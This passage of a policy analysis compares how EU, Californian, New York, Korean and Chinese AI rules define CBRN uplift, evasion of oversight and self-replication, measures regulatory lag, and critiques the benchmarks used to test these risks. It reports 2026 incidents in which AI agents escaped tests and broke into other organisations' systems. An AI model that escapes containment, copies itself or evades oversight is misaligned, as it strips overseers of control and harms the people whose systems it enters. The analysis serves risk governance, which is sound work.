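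Injury is a poor threshold for reporting replication, because the main reason to report a harmless copy is that the next one may do harm. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act that found no duty to report near misses. Legislators had a reason to keep the list short, since an emergency office can't do much with a report of every file an employee puts on the wrong computer. But the drafters could have filtered out trivial exfiltration cases by requiring evidence of increased risk, as the rule on deception does.

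### New York's first and second versions

New York's legislators had used that condition in the version of the RAISE Act that they passed in June 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted the "escape of the model weights" as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The company in the example might well have had to report the copy within 72 hours, although it could have argued that one harmless copy was not evidence of such a risk.

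Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

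The compromise adopted most of California's wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in almost the same words as SB 53. It also repeats California's finding that the state "is leading the world" in AI innovation, replacing California's name with New York's. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

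| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | As SB 53 |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | As SB 53 |
| Weapons | Creation or use | Expert-level assistance in creation or release | Creation or use | As SB 53 |
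| Evading control | Not listed as a harm | Listed | Something to test for | As SB 53 |
| Weights escape, nobody hurt | An incident if it increases the risk | Not an incident, unless the model deceives its developer | An incident if it shows increased risk | As SB 53 |
| Model covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | As SB 53 |
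| Developer with the main duties | Anyone who trains such a model | Revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training compute | As SB 53 |
| Time to report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendment broadened New York's law in some ways. It halved the number of victims required and added evading control to the ways a model can cause a catastrophe. The first version required developers to describe how they would test for such evasion, but its definition of critical harm covered a model acting on its own only if its conduct would have been a crime.

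Other changes narrowed the law. The amended version removed the first version's ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The first version also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output. This technique, called distillation, can produce a capable model with much less computation.

The change to a revenue test also affects who must comply. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the new threshold is identical to the one in SB 53. A laboratory that has spent $1 billion of investors' money on training but has almost no revenue now has only the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer, however dangerous its model is. The first version would have given it the main duties.

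An office within New York's Department of Financial Services will implement the law, and it may adopt additional reporting requirements if they would facilitate safety and transparency. It may be able to use this power to reverse one of the losses by requiring reports of escaped weights even when nobody is hurt, although a company might argue that the legislature deliberately removed that duty.

Illinois followed in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. These laws show that state legislators are willing to regulate the categories. But New York copied its definitions from California, so the match between the two states adds little independent support for those definitions.

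### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most countries have no developer of the most advanced models, so their governments must regulate companies based elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues studied 19 countries and territories in this position, plus the European Union. They searched laws, regulatory guidance, national strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026, and found 101 relevant documents. They classified individual provisions under four headings: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

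Schwab and colleagues used two risk categories, loss of control and CBRN uplift, to help decide which documents to include. A document normally qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a similar class, such as generative AI. Without such a definition, it had to address risks particular to such AI, and a provision on either loss of control or CBRN uplift was enough. They chose these two risks as markers because they considered both inherent in advanced general-purpose models and not in narrow AI systems. Their definition of loss of control includes resisting or circumventing human oversight, so it covers evasion, but it does not mention replication.

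This selection rule should make the two categories look more common than they are in AI law generally. Even so, among provisions on assessing systemic risk, only 11 mention CBRN uplift and 11 mention loss of control, compared with 21 that mention fundamental rights. Six of the 11 CBRN provisions apply before a model's release. Five of those are in EU documents, and the sixth is in a voluntary testing framework from Singapore.

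Prohibitions are even rarer. Only one of 127 provisions that prohibit a use, capability or outcome concerns CBRN weapons. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the only binding international treaty on AI, mentions neither of the two markers.

Governments that address loss of control describe it in very different ways. Ethics documents from the United Arab Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions. Under the EU Code, a signatory must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. The Australian state of New South Wales is the most specific. Its 2026 assessment framework refers to real-time kill switches and limits on self-replication, and it includes questions about whether a system resists shutdown. State agencies must use the framework, so it may affect what they buy, but it does not directly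 bind a developer in California.

Very few of these documents specify a test to measure the categories. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, two mention human uplift studies, one in the EU Code and one in the UK AI Security Institute's account of its methods. Four mention tests of whether people can stop or override a system. Only 22 per cent of all the provisions Schwab and colleagues found are in binding law.

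A high count doesn't mean strict regulation, because a long guidance document can contain many provisions and still bind nobody. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately, partly for the languages their team could read, and warn against generalising from them. They left out defence and national security, which may have some rules on weapons. They also based their four headings partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete than a neutral scheme might. The finding that the categories are rare outside the EU is probably still sound, because the selection rule favoured finding them.

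### South Korea after the Seoul summit

South Korea is a good test of whether the Seoul Ministerial Statement influenced national law. It co-hosted the summit, its ministers endorsed the paragraphs on weapons and oversight, and its National Assembly passed a binding Framework Act on AI seven months later.

The Act and its 2026 enforcement decree impose duties on companies that build AI models. Like the EU's law, they include a training-compute threshold and a power to designate models. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their survey that had legislated binding duties for such developers on its own initiative. But they report that the Act names no catastrophic danger. It refers to risks in general and to subjects such as critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. It does not name weapons, evasion or replication as risks, although the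 country's ministers had endorsed specific wording on all three.

The Korean Act's general duties may still cover these categories. The articles of the EU AI Act don't name them either, and a Korean regulator could reasonably treat a biological weapon as a danger to public health. Evasion of oversight would be harder to fit under any of the Korean Act's headings, and the regulator would have no equivalent of the EU Act's Recital 110 to cite. Schwab and colleagues recorded a danger only where a specific passage named it, so their finding about the Korean Act's wording doesn't settle how far its general duties extend. They also relied on AI-assisted translation for Korean texts, with checks by an outside expert.

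The clearer gap is in reporting, because neither the Act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. If the model in the California example had escaped from a Korean developer and injured someone, the developer would have had no duty under either text to report it as a serious AI incident. South Korea's guidelines for financial companies do call for immediate reports of AI incidents that could become systemic, but they are voluntary. In mid-2026 the government was consulting on further rules for the most computationally intensive models, which may fill part of the gap.

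The summit therefore seems to have had little effect on the Act's list of risks. It may have encouraged the National Assembly to legislate at all, but the Act's wording can't show whether it did.

### China's framework

China did not join the ministers' statement, but its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* covers dangers that the Korean Act leaves out. A national standards committee published the framework in September 2025 with guidance from the country's internet regulator. It warns that AI could spread knowledge and capabilities for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that people might lose control of advanced systems. The first edition, from 2024, also mentioned self-replication, which SB 53 does not.

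The reference to missiles resembles the Seoul ministers' "means of delivery", but both phrases are common in arms control, so the similarity doesn't show that one text borrowed from the other. The framework is guidance and sets no casualty threshold or fines of its own. A Chinese developer that ignored the passage on self-replication would not be breaking a statute, although officials could later turn the passage into a binding standard.

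## Measuring the lag and updating the text

OpenAI published its account of GPT-4, which includes a brief argument about models that copy themselves, on 14 March 2023. The European Commission could not fine a company for failing to assess that danger until 2 August 2026, 1,237 days later. This figure is easy to misuse because it depends on the chosen starting point and combines several kinds of delay.

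### Counting the days

Anyone can repeat the measurement in four steps:

1. Choose the research statement that first describes the category, and record its date.
2. Choose one document for each legal stage (naming, adoption, application and enforcement), and check its date against an official text.
3. Subtract, counting the day of the research statement as day zero.
4. Repeat the subtraction from another starting point that a critic might prefer, and report both results.

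The second step matters because commentators have given dates a year apart for when the AI Act's rules took effect. A footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets up the Act's scientific panel, confirms that the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. The first recital in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the law that amended the Act in 2026, confirms that the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, gives the same date as the Commission for the start of enforcement powers, 2 August 2026.

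There are 1,237 days between 14 March 2023 and 2 August 2026. That is 1,096 days to 14 March 2026, including the leap day in 2024, plus another 141 to 2 August.

| Stage | Date | Self-replication and CBRN uplift, from 14 March 2023 | Evasion of oversight, from 24 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | 129 days | Not named |
| G7 code | 30 October 2023 | 230 | Not named |
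| American executive order | 30 October 2023 | 230 | 159 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 435 | 364 |
| AI Act published | 12 July 2024 | 486 | 415, if "issues of control" counts |
| Final Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | 849 | 778 |
| EU duties apply to new models | 2 August 2025 | 872 | 801 |
| Commission can enforce them | 2 August 2026 | 1,237 | 1,166 |
| Older models must comply | 2 August 2027 | 1,602 | 1,531 |

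The table uses publication as the date of adoption. Counting to the Council's final vote instead would give 434 days for replication, 52 fewer.

CBRN uplift has the same starting date as replication because OpenAI's account of GPT-4 also compared how much the model and search engines help experts. The count is not adjusted for the differences in which weapons the texts cover.

The count for evasion of oversight starts later, with the paper by Shevlane and colleagues that listed the abilities and tendencies a model would need to evade oversight. The legal dates are also less certain, because Recital 110 does not name evasion. On a strict reading, the EU first named it in the Code. California's SB 53, which does name evading control, became law 859 days after the paper.

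Choosing a different starting point can change the measured lag by years. Stephen Omohundro predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an advanced system built without special precautions would try to copy itself to other machines. An official text first named replication about fifteen years later. For weapons uplift, the White House named the danger six months before the laboratory comparisons of January 2024, which were the first to test it with proper control groups. Both counts are legitimate, but the first starts from an argument and the second from a measurement.

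### Where the time went

Naming replication took 129 days, about a tenth of the total. The EU's legislators had finished by day 486. The other 751 days, or 61 per cent, were waiting periods they had written into the Act: 386 days before the duties applied and another 365 before the Commission could penalise breaches. These two periods are the same whichever research statement the count starts from.

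The first part went quickly because a bill already existed. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the negotiators only had to insert a borrowed list. The list appeared in the leaked draft 37 days after the G7 published its code. The Act took 37 months from proposal to final vote. At that pace, a separate bill proposed on the day of the G7 code would have reached its final vote at the end of November 2026.

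Even so, 216 days passed between the political agreement of December 2023 and publication, while lawyers and translators prepared the text and the two institutions voted.

The transition periods are harder to judge. Companies needed time to understand their duties, and the Code that was supposed to explain them came out only weeks before the duties applied. Fining a company in September 2025 for misreading a text it had first seen in July would have been unfair. But during the year without enforcement, the Commission could not compel answers from a company that ignored its duties. A shorter period would probably have been enough for developers that had published their own safety frameworks.

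The transition is longer still for older models. Arab48 notes that a model's release date and type affect which duties apply, so knowing the developer is not enough to determine them. For example, the Act gives Anthropic until August 2027 to make Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, comply, but a model Anthropic released that September had to comply immediately.

A government can act much faster by executive order than by statute, but an order is much easier to cancel. President Biden signed his executive order, which included a duty to report tests for self-replication, 230 days after OpenAI's account appeared. President Trump revoked it 448 days later, before the EU's duties had begun to apply.

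A code of practice falls in between. The EU's drafters took about a year to write theirs and could include detail that legislators would have struggled to agree on. But they could start only after the Act was final, so that year added to the time already spent on the statute.

### EU enforcement up to November 2026

The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The office first used its new powers on 29 August 2026, day 1,264, when it sent companies formal requests for information.

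Reports of these requests differ. Arab48 reported that more than 30 companies had received questions about safety and security. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The 30-odd companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules and summarise their training data, while an undisclosed number of developers received questions about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq's version is more convincing because it explains that the AI Office chose the 30-odd companies because they had not published the summaries or taken part in its informal talks.

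The next round concerned the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German news report, explains that the Commission had so far only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, because it found their voluntary answers insufficient, and had not established a breach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) loosely described this in mid-October as an investigation.

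On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She described information requests as the first step and a formal investigation as a possible next one.

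Lawyers doubt whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing, because the Act exempts research and testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules don't apply during a test but do apply once the model gets out and affects the EU market. This is sensible policy, but the exemption has no obvious exception for escapes. It does exclude tests in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test becomes one when it reaches the live internet, although the phrase seems meant for planned trials. If a company contests the point, the Court of Justice may have to decide, which would add to the lag.

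### Model progress over the same period

Comparing the delay with how fast models improved is one way to judge its effect. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the week after the EU's duties began to apply. In May 2026, three months before the Commission could enforce those duties, METR added an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

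The number of doublings between two models is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their horizons:

GPT-4 to GPT-5: log₂(214 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 5.9
GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview: log₂(960 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 8.1

The horizon doubled about six times before companies had any duty under the Act, and at least eight times before the Commission could punish them for neglecting that duty.

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from a revised set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. In March it corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. The correction hardly matters here, because taking 20 per cent off GPT-5's figure still leaves 5.6 doublings. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. This is a bigger problem, because it means nobody can say how far past eight doublings the models had gone.

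Most of METR's tasks involve software, which also limits the comparison in a way that no correction can fix. A model that can do a day's programming is not necessarily better at helping a novice grow a virus. The time horizon is more relevant to replication, which requires a model to carry out a long series of computer tasks without help.

### Naming a danger before anyone has measured it

The law was early relative to the evidence on replication. When the White House list named self-replication, the only test of a real model had ended in failure. The AI Act was published 17 months before the UK AI Security Institute reported success rates above 60 per cent on some component tasks. If the naming lag is measured from the institute's report to the White House list, it is about minus 29 months.

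The enforcement lag is then plus 8 months, so legislators who acted on an argument in 2023 had an enforceable duty in place at roughly the time measurements began to justify one. If they had waited for the report and then taken as long as the AI Act took from proposal to enforcement, companies would have faced no enforceable duty until about 2031.

This early start did little harm, because the duty that followed is mainly to test and report. But legislators who act early have to choose words before anyone knows what form the danger will take in practice. Recital 110 refers to models "making copies of themselves", but the incidents the Commission was asking about three years later mostly involved agents breaking into other people's computers.

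### Theories of legal delay

Scholars have long argued that law falls behind technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma: a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but hard to change once the harm is clear, because too many people depend on it by then. Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, helped popularise the term "pacing problem" for the growing gap between fast innovation and slow legislatures, courts and agencies.

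*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) applies a similar argument to the AI Act. Legislators drafted the Act before agents were widely used, and they tacitly assumed that a system has clear limits when it goes into service, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each duty belongs to an identifiable company. An agent that plans, uses tools and adapts its behaviour fits all three assumptions poorly. The paper also argues that effective supervision needs technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for.

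Critics think it is misleading to describe law and technology as being in a race. Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), separates several problems that people lump together as law falling behind. A new technology may call for a new rule, make it unclear how an old rule applies, cause a rule to cover too much or too little, or make a rule obsolete. Meg Leta Jones, in *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018), objects to treating technology as the cause and law as the effect, because legal decisions also influence how people understand and build a technology.

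The dates in the table favour the critics on one point. Legislators named the danger within months, and the largest share of the delay was a transition period they chose. On the pacing account, most of the delay should have come from noticing the danger and agreeing on a text. Bennett Moses's categories also lead to more useful remedies than telling legislators to hurry, which would resolve neither the dispute over escaped models nor the gap around protein-design models. The dispute is about how the law applies, which the Commission can clarify with guidance or a court can settle. The gap exists because the rule covers too little, and only an amendment can reliably close it.

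Gardhouse and colleagues are still right about institutions. The AI Act covered replication early, but the Commission was late in naming the people who were supposed to interpret that text. It adopted rules for the scientific panel in March 2025, invited applications that June and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). For the first 303 days that companies had duties under the Act, no panel existed to warn the AI Office about a dangerous model.

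### Ways of changing the rules

Legislators can reduce the damage from outdated wording by letting someone change parts of a law without passing a new one. The table lists the main ways to update the European and Californian rules.

| Means | Who can start it | How long it takes | Used by late November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on the thresholds | European Commission | Drafting, then three to six months for objections | No, but the compute threshold was under review |
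| Designation of a model | European Commission, alone or after an alert | No fixed period | Apparently not |
| Qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Two weeks for the AI Office to respond | Apparently not |
| Review of the Code | AI Office | No fixed period; the first version took a year | Apparently not |
| Annual review under SB 53 | California's Department of Technology | Every year, then however long a new law takes | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
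| Amending the AI Act | European Commission, then Parliament and Council | About seven months for the 2026 Omnibus | Yes, but not for the three categories |

The Commission can change technical details of a law through delegated acts, using powers that the legislators have given it. Article 51 of the AI Act (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires the Commission to use these acts to amend the thresholds for systemic risk. Under Recital 111 (as reproduced by the European Commission), the compute threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and capability benchmarks should supplement it.

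Under the rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. They can also revoke the Commission's delegated power. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute used a stricter version of METR's measure and estimated a doubling time of about four months. Although the procedure is far quicker than passing a new law, at that rate the models' time horizon could more than double during an extended objection period alone.

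The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. Under *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

An alert needs the votes of at least 31 of the panel's 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, ask for changes or close the matter. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information first, so the decision may take longer. A member whom the Commission has appointed to lead a task needs the support of only a third of the panel to ask the Commission to request documents from a company.

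The payment rules may discourage alerts. The Commission pays experts for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Experts can also prepare alerts on their own initiative, but the Commission's regulation makes no provision for paying them for that. An expert who suspects that a model can replicate may therefore have to build the case and persuade 30 colleagues without being paid.

The panel has influenced enforcement less formally. After a special meeting on 9 October 2026, its members contributed questions to the requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment and explain what they had changed as a result. At the panel's next meeting, on 23 November, members were still working out the scope of their first projects on CBRN risks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel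 holds second regular meeting*.

The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code as appropriate, but sets no date. Revising the Code is the most direct way to change the categories, since its appendix lists the specified risks. If the AI Office and the drafters agreed that breaking out of a test environment deserved its own entry, they could add one without asking Parliament, though a company such as Meta could still decline to sign the Code.

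The 2026 amendments slightly simplified this process by removing the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act. According to the recital on this change, codes have "limited legal effect" and don't need such approval. But the Commission can also no longer give a code general validity across the EU, which would have been one way to strengthen it.

**California's annual review.** SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review each year whether the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer still fit the technology, and to send its recommendations to the legislature. The review does not have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk. It can therefore lead to a new compute threshold, but the department does not have to consider whether replication belongs in that definition or whether "expert-level assistance"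 is a good measure of uplift. Legislators would have to raise those questions themselves, and any change to the definitions would require a bill.

The EU's review process has a similar gap. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to consider each year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices, but neither list mentions systemic risks from general-purpose models. A wider evaluation is due by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

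**The Digital Omnibus.** The EU has shown that it can amend the Act quickly when it wants to. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The legislators brought it into force three days after publication because deadlines were about to pass. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. They also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, citing the spread of "nudification" apps since the original Act.

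Within about seven months, the EU adopted an enforceable prohibition on a harm that had grown since 2024. The EU probably moved this quickly more because the harm already had many identifiable victims than because of anything in the procedure. The Omnibus did not change Recital 110, and its own recitals propose no new compute threshold. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written during the negotiations, noted that the postponements did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

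The amendment may help with staffing. Its recitals call on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent experts to do its work within a reasonable time, though recitals are not legally binding. The organisation Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

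Most of the faster procedures change which models or companies the rules cover rather than the list of dangers. Faster updates are reasonable for a compute threshold like 10²⁵ FLOP, which goes out of date in a predictable direction. But descriptions of danger also go out of date, and outside the Code nobody has a regular duty to review them. The scientific panel would be well placed to review them every year, because it already has the expertise and can publish its opinions without waiting for the Commission to propose a law.

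## Checking a legal text for distortion

Anyone who reviews how a law describes a danger, whether on the EU's scientific panel or outside it, should write down one research definition of each risk category before reading the legal text, then compare the law's wording with it. Researchers disagree about some of the definitions, so a reviewer who chooses one afterwards may be tempted to pick whichever makes the law look worst.

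The essential part of the definition of uplift is the comparison with what a person could do without the model. For evasion, the essential part is that the people responsible cannot see, correct or stop what the model does. For replication, it is that the copies keep running and nobody approved them.

### Seven questions

The reviewer can then ask seven questions about each category.

1. Did the drafters narrow it? The Seoul ministers left out radiological and nuclear weapons, which the G7 code had included.
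2. Did they widen it? The G7 added "training other models" to the White House's item on self-replication.
3. Did they merge it into another category? The Seoul ministers treated replication as one way of evading oversight.
4. Did they remove a qualification? Recital 110 omits the G7's reference to non-state actors.
5. Did they move it to a part of the text that binds nobody? The AI Act names weapons and replication only in a recital.
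6. Did they tie it to an amount of harm? California's SB 53 covers only risks of mass casualties or very costly damage.
7. Did they replace it with a proxy? The AI Act uses training compute to presume which models are dangerous enough to regulate.

A change that gets a "yes" may still be justified. Drafters may widen a category so that testing starts early, or add a harm threshold so that small companies don't have to report trivial events. One change can also get a "yes" on two questions, since removing a qualification usually widens a category.

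| Text | CBRN uplift | Evasion of oversight | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, 2023 | Widened to nuclear weapons; no baseline | Not named | Widened to "training other models"; no mention of approval |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Narrowed to chemical and biological weapons; no baseline | Close to the research definition | Merged into evasion; keeps the condition about approval |
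| AI Act, 2024 | Only in a recital; compute as a proxy | Not named; "issues of control" in a recital | Only in a recital, with the G7's addition; compute as a proxy |
| Code of Practice, 2025 | Widened to accidents and to greater harm from capable attackers | A capability to consider; partly merged into loss of control | A capability to consider; merged into loss of control |
| SB 53, 2025 | "Expert-level assistance" as a proxy; tied to a harm total | Covers control but not oversight; tied to a harm total | Not named; "exfiltration" of weights is the nearest term |
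| South Korea's Framework Act | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The Seoul statement is the only one of these texts that keeps the condition that nobody approved the copying. Without that condition, an engineer who tells a model to start a second copy of itself has arguably caused the event the law is meant to address. A company's lawyers could interpret the law to exclude this case, but they would be restoring a condition that evaluators thought obvious.

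Legal texts convey the comparison that defines uplift almost as poorly. SB 53's exception for public information comes closest to stating a baseline, but the law's test of "expert-level assistance" doesn't measure uplift.

Such changes can spread when one legislature copies another. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York adopted most of the law's definitions six months later. A reviewer who finds a problem in one text should therefore look for the same problem in the texts that borrowed from it.

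### Mistakes and decisions

The reviewer also has to decide whether a change was a mistake or deliberate, because the remedies differ. The EU's institutions can correct a mistake in a law by publishing a corrigendum. Reversing a deliberate change requires legislators to vote again, so the reviewer has to persuade them that the change was wrong.

The dropped "which" in Recital 110 is clearly a mistake, since the sentence doesn't make sense without it and nobody gains from the omission. The missing comma in "design acquisition" is probably a mistake too, since the Code's drafters restored it.

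By contrast, California's legislators knowingly made a change to their reporting rule that looks like an oversight. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report that a model's weights have escaped unless someone is hurt or the model deceived the developer. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee lists this change among the amendments, which it describes as limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm".

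The same amendments merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. A capability therefore matters mainly as a possible cause of mass harm, whereas researchers usually measure it on its own. The amendments also exempted lawful activity of the federal government. This exemption is best read as a political decision about what a state should regulate, since it is unrelated to how dangerous a model is.

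Many changes have no stated reason. The Seoul ministers negotiated their paragraph on weapons, so they probably left out nuclear weapons on purpose, but they didn't say why. A reviewer should record the omission as "unexplained". Even a deliberate change counts as distortion if the meaning differs from the research definition, and a reviewer can describe the effect without knowing the motive.

### What the best-known tests measure

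A legal text can describe a danger accurately and still achieve little if companies check for it with tests of something else. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how much of the Code's list of capabilities and propensities the best-known benchmarks cover. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models.)

The researchers checked public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these companies reported. They left out coding and mathematics tests and chose five of the rest, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and BBQ, a test of social bias. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, to see whether it did any better. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

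There were too many questions to classify by hand, so Prandi and colleagues used a language model. They first had experts label a sample of 597 questions, then compared three models' labels with the experts'. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used it to label the whole set.

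On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination, a model's tendency to present false information as fact, and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. A question could have several labels, so the shares for all the categories total more than 100 per cent. Only 17 questions in the whole set, or about one in 11,500, concerned CBRN capabilities. None concerned self-replication or evading human oversight.

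The researchers also estimated how many questions bear on each of the Code's four specified risks. The figures are low for three of them, and even these overstate the coverage. For loss of control they count 844 questions, or 0.4 per cent. But 813 of these are included because they concern misalignment, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, which does not necessarily make a model easier to switch off. For CBRN they count 3,396 questions, but all except 17 concern broader matters such as a tendency towards lawlessness.

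The figure for harmful manipulation is high, at 88.2 per cent, mostly because the researchers counted questions about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions concern manipulation itself. A company could report excellent results on most of the questions counted without having tested whether its model can manipulate people.

Prandi and colleagues argue that gaps this large would remain even if a fair number of labels were wrong. They are probably right, but their check on the labels can't confirm this for the empty categories. If the experts' sample contained no question about replication, it couldn't show whether Gemini would have labelled one correctly.

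The exam format also helps explain the zeros. A written exam can hardly test whether a model copies itself to another computer, because the model needs a computer to try it on. RepliBench, a set of tasks from the UK AI Security Institute, does let models attempt such things, but it was not among the six. The paper's claim that there are "no established methods" for detecting such capabilities therefore goes too far. The researchers are right, however, to conclude that a developer can't show compliance with the Code by reporting its usual exam scores. They acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations from groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

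### Why refusing is not the same as giving no uplift

A newer project, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), tries to grade models directly on the Code's four risks. The researchers tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They reworded each item and also placed it in a simulated workplace, so that a model couldn't do well just by having seen the published version. Their website shows a grade for each company and the benchmarks behind it.

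The CBRN grade is the average of two tests. In HarmBench, the tester asks the model outright for help causing chemical or biological harm, and the model fails if it explains how. In SOSBench, the requests are more specific, and a model loses marks if its answer would make the person more capable than general knowledge would. The website also shows a third test, WMDP, with multiple-choice questions about making weapons, but doesn't count it towards the grade.

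The results for the two companies are worst-case scores, which use a model's lowest score across the versions of each item.

Anthropic: (94.4 + 77.0) ÷ 2 = 85.7
Mistral: (18.8 + 0.0) ÷ 2 = 9.4

Both companies' models showed equal knowledge of weapons on WMDP, scoring 8.1 (a lower score means more knowledge). Their CBRN grades were very different because of what the models were willing to answer.

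A model's willingness to answer matters a great deal to safety, but it isn't uplift. A refusal shows that a model with its safeguards in place turned down one request in one form of words. A model that answers every request would do terribly on a refusal test, even if it provides no uplift because its answers are wrong or available in any library. The same test would give a good grade to a model that refuses blunt requests but answers fifty ordinary questions about growing cells, though those answers may provide a lot of uplift.

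SOSBench comes closer to measuring uplift because general knowledge serves as a rough baseline. But its graders judge only the written answer, and nobody tries to follow it. The 2025 laboratory trial showed that a novice can get answers from a model and still fail at the lab work.

Refusal scores are useful evidence in the part of an assessment that tests safeguards. The European Commission's text of the Code requires signatories to test how well their safeguards work, including when someone is trying to get round them. It separately requires them to give their evaluation teams the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A company that offered refusal scores as proof that its model lacked dangerous capabilities would have replaced the risk category with a proxy.

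Emmerson and colleagues partly address this by letting visitors include a model's general ability in the grade:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

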